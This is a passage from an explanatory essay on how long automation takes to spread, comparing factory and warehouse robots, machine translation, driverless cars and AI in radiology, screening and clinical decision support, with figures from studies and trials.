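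Adidas's *Speedfactories*, highly automated shoe plants in Germany and near Atlanta, failed more quietly. They were meant to make small batches close to customers, with a target of about 500,000 pairs a year each. In November 2019 Adidas announced it would close both. The machines could make only a narrow range of running shoes, while its Asian suppliers made hundreds of models from leather, rubber and knitted fabric, and their workers could switch between them. Adidas moved some of the technology to those suppliers, explaining that they had the know-how.

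Wages were also lower in Asia, the makers of soles and fabrics were nearby, and a million pairs a year was a tiny part of the 400 million or so that Adidas sold. The Speedfactory might have closed even if its robots could have made every shoe in the catalogue.

Factory automation can succeed despite these cases. Robots have welded and painted most of the world's cars for decades because a car body is rigid and arrives in the same position every time. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, says humanoids are in some cases a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" because simpler machines could do the same repetitive job. GM is now experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs.

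### Warehouses built around the robot

Warehouse robots succeeded by avoiding the problems that made the fluff robot fail. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012 for $775 million, made the kind of shelf-carrying robots that Autor gave as his example of simplifying the environment. They steer by coded stickers on a flat floor that people normally stay off, and they don't have to recognise the products on the shelves because people do the picking. By mid-2025 Amazon had deployed a million robots of various kinds.

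Amazon had to design buildings, shelves and jobs for the machines, much as mill owners had to build new mills for electric motors. A humanoid robot, with legs and hands, could in principle work in any existing building without alterations, but it would encounter hazards such as wet floors and people walking backwards. DeepMind has added software that adjusts a robot's path as it moves to avoid hazards, which raised the rate at which it safely finished tasks near people by 43%, according to 智东西.

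Amazon has begun to automate picking too. Its Vulcan robot, introduced in May 2025, has force sensors, as Brooks would recommend, and pushes items into crowded fabric bins. Amazon said it could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in its warehouses. In a trial of about 500,000 items, the system succeeded roughly 85% of the time, a lower rate than Apollo's at Mercedes. But most failures wasted only a few seconds, since the robot could try another item, and people nearby stowed whatever it could not.

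## Machine translation and driverless cars: two forecasts that proved too early

Elon Musk's missed target at Fremont is one of many in the history of automation, and people often cite such misses as a reason to doubt new forecasts about AI. The usual examples are machine translation and driverless cars. In both fields, experts saw an impressive demonstration and predicted a date that proved much too early. Millions of people now use both technologies, so it is possible to say what delayed them and whether the same causes still apply.

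### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English almost at once. IBM had built the system with Georgetown University. Plumb (1954) wrote in the New York Times article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the system could store. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, forecast that in "five, perhaps three" years machines might well be translating several languages in important fields.

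Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how the system worked. Its dictionary held 250 word stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents and some number codes. Six rules used the codes to choose between the equivalents or to swap neighbouring words. The stem *ugl-*, for instance, could mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the ending that followed and print "angle" after *-a* and "coal" after *-ya*.

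The program did follow its rules, but the team had chosen the sentences it translated, a little over 60. They contained no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Most were about chemistry. About 20 covered other subjects, such as law and military affairs. These impressed the reporters most, although the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for them. When Georgetown received CIA money for a full-scale project in 1956, the researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim had probably been to attract that money.

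### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, thought the goal was a mistake. His *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) describes a boy called John who finds his lost toy box, and then gives the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and many languages use different words for the two. Any reader of English picks the enclosure, because a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a fountain pen.

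Other researchers had hoped that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that the text did not contain the deciding fact, the relative size of pens and toy boxes. When colleagues suggested giving the machine such facts, he called the idea "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia. It would also need to draw inferences. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs can infer endless other facts, such as that it has more than five and fewer than nine.

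Bar-Hillel also warned of an "80% fallacy". Researchers who had resolved most of the ambiguities in a sentence supposed that the rest would take little more work, but he expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%. Similarly, if each nine in Karpathy's "march of nines" takes equal work, going from 80% to 99.9% takes about 3.3 times as much work as reaching 80%. Bar-Hillel advised having a human editor correct the machine's drafts instead of waiting for full automation.

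The US agencies that paid for the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found that Georgetown, after eight years of work, still needed editors to make its output useful, and that editing took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. One system had translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". In a test on physics documents, people who read raw machine output were 21% slower and understood 29% less than people who read a human translation.

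The committee also printed some of the 1954 sentences, which were easier to read than the output of four systems from ten years later. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison unfair, because the 1954 system handled only sentences its makers had prepared for, while the later ones had to translate any text they were given. The objection is fair, and the same difference explains why the 1954 demonstration had misled people.

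The committee criticized the quality of machine translation and also found no shortage of translators for it to relieve. About 500 translators were looking for work through the government's Washington employment office, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The report ended most American government funding for about twenty years, although Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the agencies had already been losing faith and cutting budgets for four or five years.

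### What finally worked

Machine translation succeeded first on narrow subjects. From the late 1970s, a Canadian system called Météo translated the government's weather bulletins from English into French. The bulletins used a small vocabulary and much the same sentences every day, and the system left any sentence it couldn't analyse for a human translator.

*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) criticized the "overestimation of statistics", but the method that eventually worked on ordinary text was statistical. In the late 1980s IBM researchers set grammar rules aside and gave a computer the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. If *maison* often appeared in the French version of sentences that contained "house", and seldom elsewhere, the program raised its estimate that one translated the other. Google launched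 a free statistical service in 2006, and in 2016 began replacing it with neural networks, which use the context of the whole sentence. Large language models followed, and they translate well although translation was not their main purpose.

Today's models correctly translate Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. They acquired the relevant facts, or something that serves as well, by learning to predict words in enormous amounts of text, without anyone typing in a universal encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world and that no method of his time could supply it. But he wrongly extended his conclusion from the foreseeable future to all time. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, would "never approach" that of qualified human translators. Dostert's forecast was about half a century too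 early, and Bar-Hillel ruled out something that has since happened for many kinds of text.

Translators' work has changed as he recommended. Many now do *post-editing*, which means correcting a machine's draft, and agencies pay less per word for it. A translator who charges 12 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day earns $300. At six cents a word for post-editing, she has to correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same, and the difficult passages may take as long as before.

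The effect on jobs is visible but hard to measure. In a 2025 study, the Oxford economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions by their use of Google Translate and estimated that machine translation had prevented about 28,000 new translating jobs between 2010 and 2023. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income, though people who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey. In January 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said the fund had gone from 200 translators and interpreters to 50 because of technology. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects a small increase in such jobs by 2034. Its category includes interpreters, who work with live speech in hospitals and courts, where an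 error can do more harm.

### From the desert to the city

Early demonstrations of driverless cars were less misleading, because DARPA chose the course instead of the competitors. In March 2004 the agency offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself about 142 miles across the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 six vehicles completed a 60-mile course on a closed air base, following California's traffic rules among other moving cars. Google hired several of the leading competitors and began its own project in 2009.

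The cars had gone from seven miles to city streets in under four years, and another ten seemed ample for the rest. Companies began to announce dates:

| Who | When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began a small taxi service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Ford | August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford closed down its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
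| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | People drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped paying for the service in 2024 |
| Waymo and Jaguar | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had about 4,000 cars of all makes in October 2026 |
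| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None |

Some of these companies were raising money or competing for engineers, so they had reasons to sound confident. But they spent billions of dollars acting on the forecasts, which suggests that many of the people involved believed them.

Two accidents show difficulties that the forecasters had underestimated. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. US investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time the classification changed. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The employee who was supposed to take over was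 looking at a phone.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also struck her. The car stopped, misclassified the crash as a side collision, and pulled over to the kerb as its rules required, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally right, but any driver would know not to do it with somebody under the car. Apparently nobody at Cruise had thought to program that exception. California suspended Cruise's permit, and the service never recovered.

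### How many miles prove a car safe

Even a company whose car was as safe as a human driver would have had trouble proving it. Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *R* is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, and *C* is the confidence required, the number of deathless miles needed is

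*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was below the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the end of 2015, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove such cars safe by test-driving before the public used them.

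By March 2026 Waymo, a former Google project that is now its sister company, was driving more than four million miles a week without anyone at the wheel. At that rate it would take about 16 months to cover RAND's figure of 275 million miles. Waymo had completed its first million driverless miles only in early 2023 (Waymo, 2023). By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million in its five main markets, so it passed RAND's figure in July.

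That doesn't complete the proof, because RAND's figure assumed no deaths. At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, in both cases after another vehicle ran into a Waymo that was stopped or stopping. RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, and two deaths raise the requirement to about 580 million miles. A safety engineer quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pointed out that the calculation also assumes the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo has changed its software and cars many times and has moved into new cities. The company says it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

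Serious injuries are more frequent than deaths, so the evidence about them is stronger. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of average drivers on the same streets. They had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Waymo made this comparison itself, but used crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the insurer-funded IIHS, examined about 50 million earlier miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. It found 68% fewer crashes overall of the kind people usually report to the police, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and no improvement in Austin, where the sample was small.

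The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The comparison also leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. However, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers.

Waymo's rivals can't be compared in this way because, according to IIHS, none of them publishes its driverless mileage. Amazon's Zoox opened a service in Las Vegas in 2025. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week that autumn, making it similar in size to Waymo.

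### A small area and a telephone line

Waymo got into production use by limiting where its cars drive. Before it opens a city, its staff drive the streets with laser scanners and build a three-dimensional map of the kerbs, lanes, signs and traffic lights. The car compares its sensor data with the map to locate itself to within centimetres, so its software mainly has to track whatever moves. The cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). This is Autor's method of simplifying the environment, although Waymo restricts the roads instead of rebuilding them. Météo's designers had done much the same by limiting their translation system to the weather.

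A company that controls where its cars go can also withdraw them from some roads. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July, while the rest of its service continued. Ordinary carmakers can't do this so easily, since customers expect to drive a new car anywhere.

The other concession is remote help. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it sends a request to a person, who provides information but doesn't steer. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state regulator figures showing that the cars stopped for such help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles. If each stop took a helper two minutes, the total would be about 5,400 hours for 4.08 million rides, or the working time of ten full-time employees. The real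 number of staff must be much higher, because helpers have to be available whenever a request arrives. Karpathy was therefore right that the service still has people behind it, but they now do a tiny part of the driving.

Miles driven without a passenger add to costs however well the cars drive, and Hubbard's figures also show that these made up almost 48% of the total, up from 41% in the previous quarter.

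Waymo has become much quicker at opening in new cities. Its public service started in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In July 2026 it was about to begin driving without a human in San Diego, Tampa and Denver, and by early September the service was open to the public in all three (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October it operated in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Patel had argued that bringing a general model into a new field might resemble taking a working driverless car to a new city. If he is right, these openings suggest a delay of months for each new field. But the comparison understates the difficulty for general models, because San Diego's traffic is far more like Los Angeles's than an insurer's work is like a hospital's.

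### Forecasts that were too late

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

Simon's twenty-year forecast was a common one. In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third named a date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts' dates looked much like amateurs'. This is good evidence against trusting anyone's date for human-level AI, but weaker evidence against narrower forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast 100 innovations by the end of the century. The engineer Richard Albright assessed them in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived on time,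 though about 80% of those in computers and communications had.

Some experts have also been far too cautious. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed it would take ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

AI progress in mathematics has been more surprising. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and forecasters with outstanding records put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include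 the Riemann hypothesis. The typical respondent expected a 50% chance within 27 years. As Williams reported, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about three years later, in November 2026.

People remember forecasts that proved too early better than cautious ones, partly because a missed date is news. When 2020 ended without a million robotaxis, anyone could look up Musk's promise and write about it. When a computer won at Go, the news was the victory, and few people looked up Hut's cautious forecast. Musk's dates and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists are therefore easy to quote, while a cautious forecast is forgotten unless somebody looks for it. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported Bar-Hillel's doubts when machines had translated only a few words of "artificial baby talk", but people repeat Dostert's forecast instead.

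The choice of fields has the same bias, since translation and driving are famous examples because they were slow. AI coding assistants went from demonstration to wide use within a few years, so there was little delay to write about. But a list of finished cases also leaves out technologies that have been demonstrated for decades and still haven't arrived, such as a robot that can do all the housework. Nobody can yet say how long their delays will be, and omitting them makes the typical delay look too short.

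### What the delays had in common

Machine translation took about half a century to go from its first demonstration to a useful free service. Driverless cars took 13 years from the last DARPA race to Waymo's public launch, or 34 years counting from Carnegie Mellon's truck in 1986. These intervals vary so much that they are a poor basis for predicting how long another technology will take.

The two forecasts were too early for different reasons. Dostert's method could not have translated ordinary Russian however many rules his team had written, so machine translation had to wait for a different idea, more text and faster computers. The driverless cars of 2007 already had much in common with today's, and most of the work since has gone into handling rare events and showing that the cars can handle them. For work done in words, general models have largely removed the first kind of delay, the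 wait for a method that works. They do much less to shorten the second, because people still have to test a system on enough miles, claims or patients to show that it handles rare cases.

Nearly all the forecasts that proved too late were about whether a machine could do something once, on a task with a clear result, like a game or a proof, while those that proved too early were mostly about services that have to work every day for the public. This pattern comes from a few dozen examples, chosen partly because they are well known, so it is only suggestive. But it would explain how, in the same decade, Musk's forecast about cars could prove too early and Hut's forecast about Go too late.

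Growth can disappoint even after a service works. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo's weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and extrapolated to a million by early 2026. In April 2026, California's weekly total peaked at about 330,000. The state has more than half of Waymo's cars, so the national figure was probably well short of a million. Waymo now wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which would mean adding about 16,000 in 14 months. It once planned to buy the same number from Jaguar by about 2022.

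## Medicine: accurate systems and slow use

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said at a Toronto conference in November 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most, and compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who later applied the O-ring model to automation, was there and recalls no objection from Rich Sutton or the other researcher on stage.

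The ten years are now up. Software does beat radiologists on some kinds of image, yet American hospitals can't hire enough radiologists.

### Ten years after the forecast

The United States has about 10% more active radiologists than it had ten years ago, and their case load grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026)). The Mayo Clinic's staff of radiologists in Minnesota grew by 55% after 2016, to 400 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Medical students are still entering the field. Radiology training programmes filled 97.6% of their 1,241 places in 2026, a slightly lower share than the year before (Synthesis Health, *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026)).

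Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, the third-highest pay of any specialty in a survey reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. By another estimate, their pay was 48% higher in 2025 than in 2015, but consumer prices rose by about 36% over that decade, so the real gain was about 9%.

Demand explains much of this. Americans got older, more of them had health insurance, and AI tools made scans faster and cheaper to produce, so doctors ordered more.

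Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists and could run on a single consumer graphics card. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but only 48% of radiologists used any AI at all, according to Slashdot's summary of the article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*. Counts of hospitals using AI usually include software other than radiology AI. Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals used AI or predictive models in 2023, most often to estimate which patients would get worse.

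Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thinks he was right about the direction but wrong about the timing. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as now expecting AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

### Why good test scores did not carry over

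CheXNet's pneumonia result covered one condition, but a radiologist looking at the same X-ray also checks for broken ribs, misplaced tubes and shadows that might be cancer. Marit Health's *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent* estimates that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of approved models but only a small fraction of scans. To cover everything else, a hospital would have to buy, connect and monitor dozens of products, and for many findings no product exists. General-purpose models may change this. In September 2026 *Science* published a paper on a general-purpose imaging model from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company (Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026)).

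Models also do worse on unfamiliar scanners and patients. Dark Daily, a newsletter for medical laboratories, quotes Mousa's figure of a drop in performance of as much as 20 percentage points. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues showed how this can happen by training a model to find pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other, and a network could tell which system an image came from almost every time. A model could therefore predict pneumonia partly by recognizing the hospital system.

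Researchers often score such models by the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the patients in Zech's study only by where the X-ray was taken scored 0.86. That shortcut raises the score on test images from the same two places but doesn't help at a third.

A tool can still be useful when its accuracy drops. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 20 studies, describes tools that lost accuracy in live use at several sites but still reduced deaths among high-risk patients. Only eight of the 20 studies tested a tool live, and most covered a single hospital.

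Software that read images perfectly would still do only part of a radiologist's job. According to Mousa, radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest talking to patients and colleagues, teaching and doing administrative work. In a 50-hour week, that is 18 hours of reading. If software cuts the reading by a third, to 12 hours, and the number of scans then grows by 25%, the reading takes 15 hours and the week is only three hours shorter. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that doctors spend the time they save on their other tasks, as Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts.

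### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for more than four million people with diabetes. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, and in 2018 the results could take ten weeks. Google had a system that graded a photograph within minutes and, in tests, had correctly identified more than 90% of diseased eyes and more than 90% of healthy ones. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) at Google watched nurses use it in 11 clinics.

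In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%, without grading them. Its designers had set it to reject unclear images, but some clinics had no room they could darken, and the nurses had long queues. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day of work. Nurses were annoyed when the system rejected a photograph of an eye that looked healthy to them, and some discouraged patients from taking part. Clinics also had to upload the photographs over slow internet connections. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

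Google then changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed the rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before the patient had to travel. In a later study of 7,940 people at nine Thai clinics, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system caught 91% of the patients who needed a referral, while retina specialists who checked the same images caught 85%. The system and the specialists raised about the same number of false alarms.

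Together, the two studies come close to isolating a cause. The model could judge Thai patients' eyes accurately, so poor lighting, slow internet and the referral rule must have caused most of the problems. The nurses knew about all three beforehand. Here too the designers lacked expertise, in this case about clinics, and they could have got it by asking the nurses.

### A sepsis alarm that came with the software

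Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, and prompt antibiotics save lives. Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, supplied a model that continually estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on the scale described above. When Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, it scored 0.63.

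At the alert level studied, the model raised an alarm on 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only one alarm in eight was correct. Doctors had already begun treating most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, so the alarms identified only 183 who had not been treated promptly. That is 38 alarms for each such patient. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, staff would spend more than six hours to find each one. That might be worthwhile to save a life, but people who see seven false alarms for every real one may stop checking.

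The whole fall in accuracy can't be attributed to new patients, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and Wong's team used clinical criteria. A second Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), suggests a deeper flaw. When the researchers counted every score from a patient's stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. When they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, the figure was 53%, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from signs that a doctor already suspected an infection.

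Hospitals had adopted this system without good evidence that it was accurate, partly because it came with software they already ran. Nong and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive models got them from their records supplier, and that only 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients. According to *The Deployment Gap*, a review on a personal website, a *Nature Health* survey of 3,560 American hospitals found that the ability to exchange data predicted AI adoption better than clinical need or budget did. This is a correlation, and hospitals with good data systems may differ in other ways, but it fits the sepsis case, where easy installation counted for more than accuracy. Epic has since rebuilt the model and advises hospitals to train it on their own patients first.

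### Watson's invented patients

In the 2010s, IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, to hospitals in several countries. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, trained it. In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents showing that the doctors had invented the patients in most of the training cases. There were 635 invented cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and one or two specialists for each cancer decided the right treatments.

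The hospital defended the invented cases as a way to cover a wide variety of patients, but the cases also reflected the preferences of the people who wrote them. In one test, a man with lung cancer was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The hospital said the recommendation was part of testing and involved no real patient.

Hospitals tested IBM's Watson by how often it agreed with their own doctors. One in Bengaluru found 93% agreement on 638 breast cancer cases, while a Danish hospital found about 33% and dropped the product. Available drugs and medical habits differ between countries, so advice learned from New York doctors can look wrong elsewhere even when it is reasonable. These comparisons show that Watson lacked local clinical knowledge, but not whether its advice was better or worse than the doctors'. Nobody ran a trial to see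 whether patients who followed it lived longer. IBM agreed to sell the data and software of its health division in 2022.

### One reader instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that routine or AI-supported screening. Developers had built and tested the AI software on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity*. The software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

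Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the trial's AI group had 29% more cancers detected, with 44% less reading by radiologists. The reduction in reading implies that about 88% of the mammograms had one reader instead of two. The increase in detection could mislead, since screening also finds cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors find between screenings, after a woman has had a clear result.

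The final results came out in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 82 interval cancers in the group screened with AI and 93 in the group screened without it. This difference, which headlines reported as a 12% reduction, could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and narrowly did. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms.

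Many Swedish regions have quickly started using AI, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says they need do little more than connect the software to their existing systems. The task also suits AI unusually well, because it involves answering the same question about many similar images, and a radiologist still reads every scan. But the trial tested one AI product on one type of machine, and it took nearly five years from enrolling the first woman to the final result. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to save.

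### Language models beside the doctor

General models now do better than doctors on many written cases. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which a general model outperformed physicians on many reasoning tasks, including emergency-room decisions. The researchers called for trials in real clinics, a step that MYCIN never reached.

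Several trials have since tested clinicians' use of such models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians a system that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from Google's medical system AMIE, and specialists graded both assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

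The fourth trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of family doctors. Those in the trial saw 9,691 patients.

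| Trial | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial with 50 doctors | Score on written cases | 74% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | Score on written cases | 75% | 82–85% |
| O'Sullivan and colleagues | Assessments with a clinically significant error | 24.3% | 13.1% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Patients whose treatment failed within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% |

In the 2024 trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it, yet access to the model barely improved doctors' scores. Everett's team got a larger gain from combining doctors and a model by changing how they worked together, though their model alone still scored 90%.

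In the cardiology trial, AMIE made mistakes when the record left out relevant information. For example, it had no test dates, so it decided that two measurements of a patient's heart function contradicted each other and that one must be wrong. Both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the tests. The cardiologists noted a probable clinically significant fabrication in 6.5% of cases, though AMIE often corrected itself when challenged.

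The Kenyan result is closer to no difference than the table suggests. The clinics differed in their patients and in how many of those patients saw an officer with AI. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of treatment failure with AI, but the plausible range included no effect. Expert reviewers found that officers with AI recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient with AI, and running the model cost $0.04 per patient.

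One reason for the small effect may be that the officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts judged their response unjustified in 72%. Another possible reason is that most patients in primary care recover anyway. Detecting a modest benefit in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. At the trial's pace, that would take well over two years, and the model would no longer be in use by then.

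An earlier study of almost the same tool at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and did not measure only such rare events. It found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Shroff's *Kenya's AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters* (2025). The tool could reduce errors without clearly changing patients' health if most of the errors do no lasting harm.

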